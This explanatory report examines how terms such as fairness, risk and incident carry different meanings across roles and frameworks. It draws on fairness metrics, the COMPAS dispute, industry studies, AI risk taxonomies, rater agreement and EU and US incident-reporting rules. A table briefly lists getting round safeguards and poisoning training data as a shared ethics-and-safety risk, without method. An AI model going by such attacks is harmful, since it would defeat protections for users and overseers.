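| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate (share of defaulters not flagged) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (share of good applicants flagged) | 20% | 5% |

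The engineer and a lawyer on the compliance team both read the report correctly but reach different conclusions. The engineer looks at precision and the miss rate and calls the system fair, because flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups and the system misses the same share of defaulters in each. The lawyer looks at the bottom row and sees a reason to worry about disparate impact, because a good applicant from group A is four times as likely to be rejected as one from group B.

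Nor can the engineer fix this with a small adjustment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities are tied together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. The formula follows from counting flags. The system correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of all applicants. For each correct flag it raises (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, here 0.2/0.8, or one for every four correct flags. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p, the share of applicants who would repay, gives the false positive rate, which is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B.

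If two groups have different base rates and the system's precision is the same for both, they can't also have equal false positive rates and equal miss rates unless the system makes no wrong flags. The bank could keep precision at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but only if the miss rate there rose to 80%, which would mean lending to 400 of the 500 people in group A who would default.

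The bank could also use a different cutoff for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simulated example with base rates of 50% and 30%. When both groups had a cutoff of 0.50, their false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, almost the same as the other group's. But the bank would then reject someone with a 40% risk of default from that group and accept someone with the same risk from the other. The lawyer who objected to disparate impact would have to consider whether this was disparate treatment.

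The lawyer's number isn't necessarily better either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false positive rates depend heavily on who is in each group, so a gap between them may not show unfairness. Suppose 500 more people from group A apply, all obviously able to repay, and the system flags none of them. Group A's false positive rate halves to 10%, although the bank still rejects the same 100 good applicants.

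### The argument over COMPAS

A public dispute over this problem began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. ProPublica found that, among people in Broward County, Florida, who were not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS was fair because a given score corresponded to the same risk of re-arrest regardless of race.

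Both claims could be true. In the data Chouldechova used, the re-arrest rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

It was obvious that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair, but less obvious that they were applying different tests. Academics worked out only later that no tool could pass both. Mulligan and colleagues conclude that the two sides agreed on how the tool performed and disagreed about what fairness requires in criminal justice. People can therefore argue openly about a label without seeing why they disagree.

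They could also disagree about what they were judging. Computer scientists tend to use "algorithm" for the program alone, while other scholars often include the people and institutions around it. The sociologist Angèle Christin found probation officers changing the information they entered until a risk tool gave the score they thought a defendant deserved. A senior judge told her, "I don't look at the numbers." Even a tool that passed every statistical test would not guarantee fair decisions in such a court.

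Mulligan and colleagues offer a list of questions to expose such differences, grouped under six headings: theory, relationship to society, unfairness, protection, provision and context. Under "protection", the bank's staff would have to say whom they want to protect, and under "provision", what they owe those people. The engineer might answer that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone, and the lawyer that good applicants should face the same chance of a wrongful rejection. Their answers would show them what they disagreed about, but would not settle the argument. The researchers tried the questions on COMPAS after others had already explained that dispute, so it is unclear whether the questions would help a product team find its own disagreement sooner.

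### The people who translated

Some company staff were already doing this kind of work without a formal list. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies in 17 interviews and five workshops. They included data scientists, engineers, product managers and UX practitioners (who study and design how people use a product), but no lawyers, compliance officers or executives. All had already worked on fairness, so they probably cared about it more than their colleagues did.

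They described three sources of friction. The first was evaluation, because technical staff mostly tested the model's output, while designers and product managers thought about harms that users would notice. The second was understanding. A UX practitioner said that conversations about fairness "stayed at a superficial level and went nowhere" when colleagues had not worked out what the word meant for their own users. A subject specialist found that some colleagues had never heard of representational harms, such as a system that stereotypes a group or leaves it out. The third was context, since published guidelines were too abstract to help an engineer choose a measure for a particular product.

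The participants dealt with these problems through what the researchers call *bridging*. One product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations of the model's false positives and false negatives for each use of the product. A data scientist and some UX researchers wrote a glossary that explained measures such as demographic parity with examples from their healthcare service. A designer used a deck of cards with about a hundred questions on ethics to get people arguing about what fairness meant for different users. These efforts seem to have helped. The UX practitioner who ran one set of meetings said that people finally understood each other's goals and began to use similar terms. But this is the organiser's own account, and the researchers did not test whether the colleagues would now classify the same cases in the same way.

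Companies did little to reward work on fairness. An engineer at a small company wrote a short course on fairness in their spare time, and it later became standard material for new employees. A research scientist described engineers walking out of meetings and leaving others to turn the discussion into practices. Most employers did not count such work in annual evaluations, and some colleagues expected one workshop to settle the matter. Any shared understanding of fairness therefore depended on a few volunteers, and a company could lose it if they left.

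Some participants made more progress by attaching fairness to an existing company priority, which the researchers call *piggybacking*. One company repeatedly rejected a data scientist's fairness checklist. It already required product teams to answer ten privacy questions before a launch, so the data scientist's team added fairness questions to that form. The team didn't have to persuade anyone to fill it in, and staff elsewhere began asking to work on fairness. The data scientist still wanted a separate process, because fairness and privacy can conflict.

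One product manager scored models from 1 to 10 because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores." This could count as successful coordination, since an engineer who only wants a better score may still do what the product manager needs. But it works only if a better score means less harm, and several participants doubted that it always did. One said that such numbers lost many of the nuances of fairness.

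### Testing a structured handover

Bridging takes many meetings, so a tool that did part of it would be useful. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight practitioners, some of whom said that developers' plans were too technical or scattered for colleagues to assess. The team then built AI LEGO, a web tool designed as a boundary object. A developer uses it to describe a planned system in separate blocks for stages such as building the dataset, training and testing. A product manager or designer then goes through the blocks with questions written for each stage. The full version also uses GPT-4 to generate reactions that different people might have to the plan.

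The researchers tested it on 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers wrote plans for three systems based on real AI incidents, with identifying names removed. The product managers and designers then separately reviewed their team's plans, using a different method for each plan. One method, included for comparison, was a Google document with a Microsoft table for recording possible harms.

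| Method | Average number of problems found per reviewer | Median likelihood rating (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Google document with harm table | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO with questions for each stage | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with questions and imagined people | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated how likely and how severe the problems were, without knowing which method had produced them. Their initial agreement was only moderate, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity. They settled their differences by discussion. The extra problems were rated more likely to happen than those found with the document, but the two groups did not differ significantly in severity.

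The tool changed how many problems reviewers found and how plausible those problems were. The published results don't break the problems down by type, so it is unclear whether reviewers noticed more unfairness or more of other problems, such as privacy breaches. The results also can't isolate the effect of the handover, because the format of the plan and the reviewers' questions changed together. A form with a question for every stage prompts more answers than one general table, even if the reviewer doesn't understand the plan any better.

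The setting was also easier than a real company. Team members did not know each other, reviewed each plan once in about 15 minutes, and had no launch date to meet. Nobody had to change a plan or cancel a system because of what a reviewer found. One designer liked not having to ask the developer so many questions. That would save time at work, but in the earlier interviews, asking questions was often how colleagues discovered they meant different things by fairness, so a clear plan could make such differences easier to miss.

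### Inside companies since 2023

This work has changed since the 2023 interviews. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that studies from before 2023 often described fairness testing as the work of one keen employee or a company's response to bad publicity. Later studies more often describe regular procedures, specialist jobs and checklists that teams have adapted to their products. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. If this continues, bridging may depend less on volunteers.

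More than 120 of the 161 studies report that staff lack the expertise for fairness work, and more than 120 report that companies give it less priority than other AI development. In finance, human resources and healthcare, some companies formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the people and support to do it. This is a familiar form of decoupling, in which formal policy is separated from practice.

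People in different roles had different problems with the same category. Some developers tried to make a model fair by removing sex from its data, although other data can reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. The bank example shows why this is tempting. The bank's system passes on precision and the miss rate, so a developer who leaves out the false positive rate can write an accurate report with no sign of a problem.

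Technical staff often had no training in explaining such results to managers and compliance staff. Product managers and compliance professionals felt unprepared to turn a goal such as "ensure fairness" into instructions a developer could follow. Review boards could bring these groups together and make someone responsible for the decision. But the review found that boards with outside members were still rare, and that those that existed often lacked clear authority or a place in the development process.

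Even people with the same job can interpret a risk category differently. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. One risk they discussed was unclear responsibility for an agent's actions. One developer called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it went wrong. Another wanted to separate the agent's failures from the user's, because a company would not want to fire an employee for the agent's mistake. Both could tick a box marked "accountability" and still build products that assign blame differently.

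The IBM developers mostly prioritised risks that threatened their product, such as poor performance, failures after launch and loss of users' trust. They paid less attention to wider harms such as lost jobs. Fifteen of the 35 described limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that they considered outside their role. "I'm the tech guy," said one, who called regulation "not really my concern". The researchers supplied the list of risks. They studied only developers, so the findings don't show how IBM's lawyers or executives would have ranked those risks. The findings do suggest that a common list may not change priorities much when teams have different goals.

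Assessors can look for such differences by following up on the forms they collect. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes an internal review of one organisation's AI systems. The reviewers asked for written answers, clarified them in interviews, and checked what people told them against project documents. They also used a standard template to describe selected systems. An interviewer who reads "tested for bias" on a form can ask which test the team ran and what result would have stopped the launch.

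None of these studies tests whether giving people in different roles a common vocabulary changes their decisions. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The reviewers also say researchers have paid too little attention to lawyers, compliance officers and executives, who may have the most influence over a launch.

*RiskRAG* (2025) comes closer to testing decisions. In its experiment, 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose an AI model, read a report on its risks, and then could change their choice. This can test whether a report influences an individual, but each person chose alone, so nobody had to agree on what a risk meant. A company could run a better test by giving half its product teams a common definition of fairness, with a threshold, and letting the others carry on as before. It could then compare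 which launches each half delayed and how many users later suffered harm.

### Do different meanings catch more failures?

A good argument against making everyone use "fairness" in the same way is that an engineer, a lawyer and a designer who look for different things may each catch flaws the others would miss. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and an engineer and a designer would each find 50 of them. If their findings are statistically independent, they should find about 75 between them. If the company trains both to look for the same 50, they will find only those 50.

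The interviews somewhat support this argument. Engineers who tested only a model's output could miss harms that designers noticed by thinking about its users, and some staff did not know that stereotyping counted as a fairness problem until a colleague raised it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues also cite studies in which UX researchers found such harms through users' accounts. A definition based only on error rates might have stopped people from looking for these harms.

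AI LEGO can't settle the question. Only product managers and designers reviewed the plans, so there is no group of developers to compare them with. The published results also omit how often a product manager and a designer on the same team found the same problem, which would have shown whether having both roles was better than having two people in the same role.

The argument also assumes that somebody acts on what each person finds. In the 2023 interviews, designers and product managers often had to turn their concerns into numbers before technical colleagues took them seriously. At IBM, some developers left risks to other people without being sure those people would address them. A company whose staff together notice 75 flaws could still fix only the ones that reach whoever approves the launch.

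Different meanings are therefore most useful while people are looking for problems. The bank then still has to choose a cutoff for its loan system, and no cutoff will satisfy both the engineer and the lawyer. On its form, the bank could list precision, miss rates and false positive rates for both groups, and name the person who decides between these measures. If the form had only a box marked "fair", the engineer could honestly tick it because flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the lawyer might take the tick to mean that good applicants from both groups have the same chance of getting a loan.

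## What public lists of AI risks share and where they differ

If the bank wants more categories for its form than "fair", it can take them from the lists of AI risks that universities, governments and companies publish. One of the largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a free database from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. It opened in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents. Its *Repository Update* (2025) records three rounds of additions since then, and the database now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

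Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Risk Repository* by searching for documents that classify AI risks in general and copying out their categories. They left out documents about a single industry or type of risk. They then tried to sort the risks into existing taxonomies, which they changed wherever the risks did not fit. This produced two taxonomies. One records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release. The other sorts risks into seven domains, such as "Privacy & security", and 24 subdomains. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write scam emails, the cause is human, intentional and after release, and the subdomain is fraud.

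Some of the 1,725 entries overlap, because the total includes both broad categories, such as "Privacy risks", and narrower ones, such as leaking sensitive information. The team left 219 entries out of the domain taxonomy because the original documents gave too little detail or described something that was not a risk.

Other lists are organised differently. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who wrote the Eticas taxonomy, point out that the subcategories in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describe activities rather than risks. A July 2024 NIST document on generative AI does name areas of risk, such as data privacy. IBM's Risk Atlas groups risks by stage in a system's life, and a Chinese government framework groups them by source. A company can't combine these lists by matching their headings, because one heading may name a risk and another an activity.

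### The case for a common list

Slattery and colleagues borrow the term "jingle jangle fallacies" from psychology for two mistakes that a common list should prevent: using one name for different risks, and using different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, so a company could address "privacy" by fixing the leak while doing nothing about surveillance.

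The same AI risk can quickly end up with many names. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 UK annual reports. In one check, the model was given 100 passages about AI risk and allowed to make up its own labels. It classified 96 of them and produced 107 labels, including "AI fraud exposure" and "GenAI fraud risk". The researchers merged these by hand into eight themes, such as workforce effects and dependence on outside suppliers. A common list helps here because 107 labels are too many to track usefully from year to year. But the labels came from the model rather than the companies, and merging them meant deciding which differences didn't matter.

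A fixed list did not remove the need for judgement either. When the model and a human annotator labelled passages using ten set categories of risk, their choices overlapped by an average of only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a passage would score 0.33 if the annotator chose "cybersecurity" and the model chose "cybersecurity", "reputational" and "regulatory". Jaworski and Sutton think the model was often right to add categories, which would mean that much of the gap came from categories the annotator missed.

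Another argument for a common list is that people can use it to find risks they have left out. Documents in the MIT repository cover an average of 8 of its 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% mention risks from interactions between AI systems. A company that borrowed one of the shorter lists might never consider these risks, whereas the full set of subdomains would at least prompt it to.

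The Unified Control Framework, Credo AI's list of risks and controls, could help organisations that use the same name for a risk find the same remedy. One of its controls is to set up a system for validating AI alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what people intend. The framework links this control to the risk that an AI system will pursue goals that conflict with people's. The MIT repository has a subdomain for this risk with exactly the same name, so a company that finds the risk there can look up a control in the framework. The matching name does not show whether the control reduces the risk.

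### When one category takes half the cases

A list that covers every kind of AI can be too broad for a particular workplace. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) asked 26 workers in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance to each classify five risks from AI agents using three lists. When the workers used the MIT repository's domains, 52% of their choices fell into one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

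Although the workers could answer "no good fit", they found a category at least 96% of the time with each list. But a register with half its entries under one heading won't help an executive tell a dangerous prescription from a software crash. Although it isn't called "other", "system failure" is close to being a residual category here.

One family doctor classified a case in which an AI agent prescribed the wrong medication. The doctor thought one list captured the danger to the patient, another focused on data and privacy, and the MIT list emphasised the technical failure. All of these descriptions could be true of the same event, but a hospital might send the case to a different department depending on which list it had adopted.

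The researchers had an interest in the result because the list that captured the danger to the patient was their own. They had designed it for workplace agents, so a test on workplace agents was likely to favour it. They also asked how easy the lists were to use, but that doesn't show whether two workers would put the same risk in the same category.

### "Risk management" in thirteen documents

The words for remedies vary as much as the words for risks. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 documents, including NIST's document on generative AI and the Unified Control Framework. They sorted 815 of them into 23 subcategories.

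All 13 documents referred to risk management, and 125 of the measures fell under it. But some documents never gave a structured definition, and the others differed on what the term covered. Definitions usually included identifying risks, evaluating them and acting to reduce them. NIST's also stressed governance, meaning the rules, procedures and culture around those steps, while the Unified Control Framework stressed monitoring a system after release. A company could truthfully say that it practised risk management in one of these senses without monitoring its system after release.

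More specialised terms had similar problems. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the process that Alpha and Omega used. They also found that "red teaming", broadly attacking a system to find its weaknesses, covers many methods and kinds of threat, with little consensus on who should do it. If a contract required the bank's supplier to red-team a chatbot, the supplier could meet the wording by having two employees try rude prompts for an afternoon, even if the bank expected outside specialists to spend a month trying to extract customer data.

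Four of the 13 documents did not link their measures to particular risks. Anyone who borrows a measure from these four has to work out what it is for, and two companies could adopt the same one for different reasons. That may be harmless until one of them decides its reason no longer applies and drops the measure. The 13 documents were hand-picked, well known and mostly about the most capable AI systems, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

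### The same risk in ethics and safety research

Researchers can also study different problems under the same category. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Broadly, the ethics papers are about injustice and harms that AI already causes, and the safety papers are about anticipating and preventing dangers from more capable systems.

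The two researchers drew up 60 detailed categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read the papers' titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories from the combined list. An ethics paper that fitted a safety category, or vice versa, was a sign of overlap. The researchers highlight seven shared risks, which the two fields often approach differently.

| Shared risk | Typical concern in ethics papers | Typical concern in safety papers |
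|---|---|---|
| Systems that people can't interpret | Missing or useless explanations of decisions | Understanding and controlling a model's inner workings |
| Wrongly specified requirements | Breakdowns in communication between people and AI | Not knowing how a system works or should work |
| Poor benchmarks and reproducibility | Fair outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
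| Inadequate governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their life |
| Lack of openness about data | Where data came from, including copyrighted or abusive material | How data affect capabilities and what models memorise |
| Data that change after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, getting round safeguards | Getting round safeguards and poisoning training data |

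The two fields come closest to sharing a meaning in the last row, since both now study some of the same attacks. In the first row, the shared label could mislead a buyer. Suppose the bank buys a tool that lets engineers inspect the inside of its loan model. The bank can then report progress on "lack of interpretability", but a rejected applicant still doesn't know why the bank said no.

"Value alignment" causes similar trouble. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an overloaded notion because it covers both technical methods for teaching a system people's preferences and the ethical question of whose values it should follow. Some papers apply a safety method to the ethical question. Others object that people's values conflict too much to combine into a single target. A company that promises an "aligned" model may have done careful technical work without discussing whose preferences it used.

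These differences could last a long time, because the two fields rarely discuss each other's positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found little or no engagement with the other field in 95.4% of the papers. Many of those papers didn't need to engage with it, but their authors also had few chances to notice a mismatch.

The researchers used a language model to rate engagement and then checked some of its ratings themselves. Their initial agreement with the model was modest (kappa 0.48). It rose to 0.68 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher figure does not come from independent judgements. They did not check the assignment of papers to risk categories against a second person's judgement.

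### From a label to a test

A company could try to avoid these arguments by giving each category an operational definition, which states what test or observation decides whether the label applies. The Eticas taxonomy shows how much detail this requires. It lists leakage of personal data as one risk with several *mechanisms*, or ways the leak can happen.

The version that Galdon Clavell and colleagues tested had three kinds of leakage. *Disclosure* is when someone puts personal data into the model's context and the model later reveals them to another person. *Memorisation* is when the model repeats personal data from its training, and *cross-customer contamination* is when one customer's data reach another. The firm had tests for disclosure and memorisation but none yet for contamination, which it recorded as an empty slot. Showing the gap is good practice, because a reader might otherwise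 assume that a grade for "leakage" covers all three.

Suppose the bank hires two auditors to check a customer-service chatbot for leakage. One tests for disclosure by putting customers' email addresses into the chatbot's context and trying to extract them. The other tests for memorisation by giving the chatbot the beginning of a text from its training data and checking whether it completes the text with somebody's details. Both find a leak in 40% of trials. Eticas grades memorisation more strictly, so 40% is in the top severity band for memorisation but not for disclosure. The auditors would report the same category and percentage but different severities, because they tested for different failures.

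Auditors could also disagree while testing the same mechanism. GPT-4 gave away no email addresses until the prompt included examples of a leak, so an auditor who ran only the test without examples would have recorded no serious concern. The rating also depends on how an auditor combines results. If a model leaks 84% of email addresses and no phone numbers, and the auditor runs equally many trials of each, the pooled rate is 42%, which is below the top band for disclosure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues calculate a separate rate for each type of data so that averaging doesn't hide the worst one.

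The Eticas taxonomy makes these choices easy to see for leakage, but Eticas, which sells audits, keeps most of its tests and severity scales private. Other auditors can use its published names and attach their own tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say the resulting audits would be comparable "at the conceptual level". A client could tell that two audits covered the same named risk, which is useful, but couldn't tell from the grades which system leaks more.

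### How often raters agree

Many AI risks have no automatic test, so a person has to decide whether a case fits a given category. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside their team would sort new risks into the repository's categories consistently, and they recommend such a study. Other researchers have measured agreement on narrower tasks, and their results are very mixed.

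Agreement tends to be high when the categories are few and concrete. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures in running AI services into four causes, including infrastructure and operational failures. They refined their rulebook on a sample, and when they later relabelled 31 incidents as a check, agreement was high (kappa 0.89).

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) shows how far agreement can vary within one list. Two annotators classified 300 records of how people and institutions responded to AI incidents. Kappa was 0.91 for interventions by courts and law enforcement but only 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest. The annotators agreed on 97% of the records for conflict-of-interest protections, nearly always because neither had applied the label. At least one annotator applied it to ten records, and both applied it to only one.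 Ten records are too few for a precise estimate, but a company counting these protections would get three from one annotator's labels and eight from the other's.

Coders often agree less on categories that call for more interpretation. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders separately labelled 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters. Alpha was below 0.80, the usual minimum, for labels of how the system had failed, so the researchers treat findings that depend on those labels as provisional. Judgements of harm can be more reliable, though. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), seventeen people rated the harmfulness of models' answers on a five-point scale and reached an alpha of about 0.80.

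Agreement is considerably lower on difficult cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on whether prompts were safe or harmful. The researchers deliberately chose borderline prompts that a safety filter had got wrong, so 0.55 is a poor guide to ordinary prompts. It may be a better guide to the cases people argue about at work, because obvious cases rarely need discussion.

*DisaBench* (2026) studied harms to disabled people from language models. Its annotators disagreed about 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and answers, or 27%. Agreement (kappa) was only 0.09 for "Pity" and 0.18 for "Erasure", and was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Another rater then settled the disputes by calling 57 of the pairs harmful and 86 safe, which gave an overall harm rate of 23.6%. The final figure alone does not show how much it depended on that rater. The rate would have been about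 13% if they had called every disputed pair safe, and 40% if they had called every one harmful.

Some of the disagreement in *DisaBench* was about severity. When four annotators rated the prompts alone, they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, but one annotator's median rating was 2 and another's was 4. If a company required staff to report anything rated 4 or above, these annotators would report very different numbers of cases.

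More detailed definitions can make labelling more consistent. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three language models with the same detailed definitions were unanimous more often than three human annotators. The humans sometimes put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm instead of non-violent crime, when both could apply. They also flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, although the definitions required more than alarming words. The models followed the text more consistently, but they will also consistently miss any real danger it omits.

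These studies mostly compare people doing the same task for the same project. An engineer and a compliance officer might well agree less, because they have different training and different reasons to want a case in or out of a category, but none of the studies tested that.

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025, *Who Sees the Risk?*) tried to explore such differences between groups without asking real people. They used a language model to list people with a stake in three AI systems, such as surgeons and patients for a medical system. They then used IBM's software, which also relies on a language model, to judge which risks in the Risk Atlas applied to each. The simulated groups disagreed about 20 of 30 risks for a fraud-detection system, 14 of 25 for a self-driving vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical system.

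These counts are poor estimates of real disagreement. The researchers counted a conflict if any one of eight or nine simulated groups differed from the others. They also counted a risk for a group only if the software listed it for every rewording of the prompt that produced any risks. Some rewordings changed only punctuation or spelling, so a change in punctuation could create a conflict. The method might still give a company useful questions to ask its actual surgeons and patients.

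### Do mappings between lists solve the problem?

One reply is that organisations don't need a single list if somebody maps the existing ones onto each other. A mapping links each category in one list to its nearest equivalents in another, so a company can keep its own terms and still answer a regulator or customer who uses different ones.

Mappings are useful for finding relevant documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers at MIT and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University have linked more than 1,000 AI governance documents to common taxonomies. A lawyer should therefore be able to find the ones that deal with fraud without reading them all.

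A mapping links the names of risks, but somebody still has to check that the definitions match. Galdon Clavell and colleagues go further than a simple table of equivalents by marking each link as exact, close, broader, narrower or merely related. They map leakage of personal data to seven other frameworks and call the match with the MIT repository exact. Yet the repository's category also covers systems that correctly infer private information, such as guessing from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, and a test for repeated email addresses would not detect such inferences.

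The paper's entry for unequal outcomes among protected groups has ten links, none of them exact. One link marked as close is to the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, which the paper elsewhere describes as "distinct and narrower" than the Act's general duty on bias. A compliance officer who saw only the word "close" might think that a test for bias also showed compliance with the ban.

Errors can also build up when people match risks from one list to the next. One list's "training-data leak" may be close to a second list's "privacy", which may be close to a third list's "surveillance". Each match is reasonable, but a training-data leak and surveillance have little in common.

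Definitions also change after somebody has mapped them. Eticas has since broadened its category from personal data to sensitive information in general, renamed it, and increased the number of mechanisms from three to four. The old web identifier now redirects to the new category, so a reader who follows the link in an old audit report will find a broader risk than the auditor tested. Eticas guards against this by recording which version of the taxonomy each audit used.

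Even a category's number can be ambiguous. In the March 2026 paper on the MIT AI Risk Repository, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The project's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses the two numbers. If two companies recorded only "4.2", one could mean fraud and the other a cyberattack.

Organisations could check a mapping with fairly little effort by asking people who use each list to classify the same 20 past incidents separately. If the mapping links two categories but the groups put different incidents in them, the link is wrong or at least needs a note. For a risk that has a test, the organisations would also have to compare the mechanism, the procedure and the severity scale. The bank should ask both of its auditors for those details before it decides which chatbot grade to trust.

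## "Risk" and "incident" in AI law and standards

Companies can choose which public list of AI risks to use, but not which legal definitions apply to them. The bank's compliance officer may have to work with two official definitions of "risk" at once, and with several of "incident", most of which come with a deadline.

### Risk to whom?

Many companies already follow the risk management standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standard vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity ...".

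*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) compares the ISO and EU AI Act definitions of risk. ISO's definition includes good outcomes, such as a product selling better than expected, whereas the Act's covers only harm. More importantly, ISO focuses on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act focuses mainly on people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

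Suppose the bank's loan-scoring system wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year, each of whom would have earned the bank €150. The bank loses €30,000, which hardly matters when its annual profits are €50 million. A risk manager whose objective is profit could honestly rate the system low risk. But if each applicant borrows elsewhere at an extra cost of €1,000, they lose €200,000 in total, nearly seven times as much as the bank. Some may not get a loan at all. If most of the 200 belong to one ethnic group, the bank may also have broken discrimination law. The compliance officer, who has to consider harm to applicants, could just as honestly rate the system high risk.

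Golpayegani and colleagues describe a real system with a similar imbalance. Uber used facial recognition to check that only the registered driver was using an account. If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract and their licences. Drivers from ethnic minorities in particular reported failures and unfair dismissals. Losing a driver presumably affected Uber much less than it affected the driver, since Uber could find a replacement fairly easily.

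Under ISO's definition, the bank could still make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and the 200 rejections would then count against that objective. But that is the bank's choice, whereas the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to the people affected. A risk form could serve both purposes if it rated risks to the bank and to applicants separately.

The Act defines risk in terms of probability and severity. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act* points out that these terms suggest a calculation, while risks to fundamental rights call for qualitative judgement. An engineer can estimate how often a lending system wrongly rejects applicants, but it is much harder to say how severe it is to be refused a loan because of one's ethnic origin, or how that compares with a broken leg. Two compliance officers could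 therefore both follow the Act and rate the same risk differently.

### The missing standard

The EU expected harmonised standards, which are technical documents from European standards bodies, to settle many of these details. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. ISO's documents were an obvious starting point, but Golpayegani and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that these documents focus on the organisation and miss the people the Act is meant to protect. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible, have been drafting their own standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228.

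Golpayegani and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the harmonised standards were still unpublished after their deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this delay as one reason for postponing the main rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, companies that want to prepare can work from ISO's standards, but they may get used to a meaning of "risk" that they will later have to change.

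### Who has to report an incident

Legal definitions of "incident" differ in which events they cover, how serious those events must be, and what a company must do about them.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In force on paper |
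| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
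| OECD definitions | Nobody has to report | AI incidents and hazards | None | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

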